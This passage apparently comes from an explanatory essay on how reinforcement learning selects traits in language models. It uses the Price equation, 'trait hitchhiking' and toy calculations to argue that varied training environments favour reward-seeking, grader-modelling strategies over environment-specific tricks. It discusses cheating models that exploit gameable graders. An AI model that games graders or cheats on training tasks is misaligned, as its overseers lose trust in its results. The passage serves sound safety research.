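Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose each answer either has a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, or lacks it. For a small training step, the simplest form of the equation is

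change in q ∝ q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀).

Here q is the share of answers with the trait, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the other answers. If r₁ is 0.9 and r₀ is 0.4, the right-hand side is about 0.005 when 1 answer in 100 has the trait and 0.125 when half do. The trait therefore spreads slowly at first and then much faster. If no answer has the trait, q is 0 and training cannot increase it.

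A trait can spread during training if it occurs more often in answers that earn more reward, even if it doesn't cause the higher reward. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". When they trained language models, their estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, also measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing them.

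The forum post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Imagine that each environment has a trick that works only there, while working out what the grader wants succeeds everywhere. This general strategy starts out a thousand times less likely than each trick. There are 20 rounds of training, divided equally among N environments, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that works in the environment where it takes place. A trick then gets 20/N doublings and the general strategy gets all 20. By the end, the weight of the general strategy relative to each trick is

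2^(20 − 20/N) / 1000.

With one environment, the general strategy is still a thousand times less likely. With two, the odds are about even, and with four they are 33 to 1 in its favour. More variety helps the general strategy because the model gets less practice at each trick, not because the strategy itself improves.

In real training, the doubling would slow as the model approached the maximum reward, and a general strategy might be harder to carry out than a trick. *Physics of RL* describes a more developed toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out even rarer and still win if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

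The same argument applies to a cheating character, which would also succeed everywhere and get just as much practice if every environment had a flaw. Including environments with sound graders could make training favour one over the other. Suppose half the environments can be gamed, and both strategies earn 1 point there. In the other half, the cheat earns nothing, while the reward-seeker tries to solve the problem and earns 0.6 points on average. Across all environments, the reward-seeker averages 0.8 points and the cheat 0.5, so training favours the reward-seeker. In the UK reproduction, the same exploits were available on every problem, so training never penalised hacking models for cheating where it didn't work.

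### Why the looping boat was not a reward-seeker

A reward-seeker has a representation of the grader, and its behaviour depends on its beliefs about that grader. The boat agent gave up the race for points, but this alone doesn't make it a reward-seeker. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model can consistently earn high rewards without having any concept of reward.

The boat agent's training could not distinguish hitting the lagoon's targets from doing whatever the scoring rule rewarded, because the two were always the same. The agent never reasoned about a grader during play, so q was 0 and no amount of training could have increased it. Even if the agent had started with a general strategy for pleasing graders, training in a single environment would have given that strategy no advantage over circling in the lagoon.

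A language model has read about examiners and test scores before its first reward, so it may already reason about a grader occasionally when developers start training it on many kinds of task. The reward-seeking explanation therefore also relies on pretraining, but it links the behaviours through the concept of a grader instead of the concept of cheating. There is some evidence that models use such a concept. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that steering the model against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

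Some older agents did have information about their rewards. The CoinRun agent's critic predicted rewards from the agent's distance to the wall, not from what the game rewarded. Shah and colleagues' agent could observe its rewards directly, but it kept following its misleading partner after it began losing points, when a reward-seeker would have stopped.
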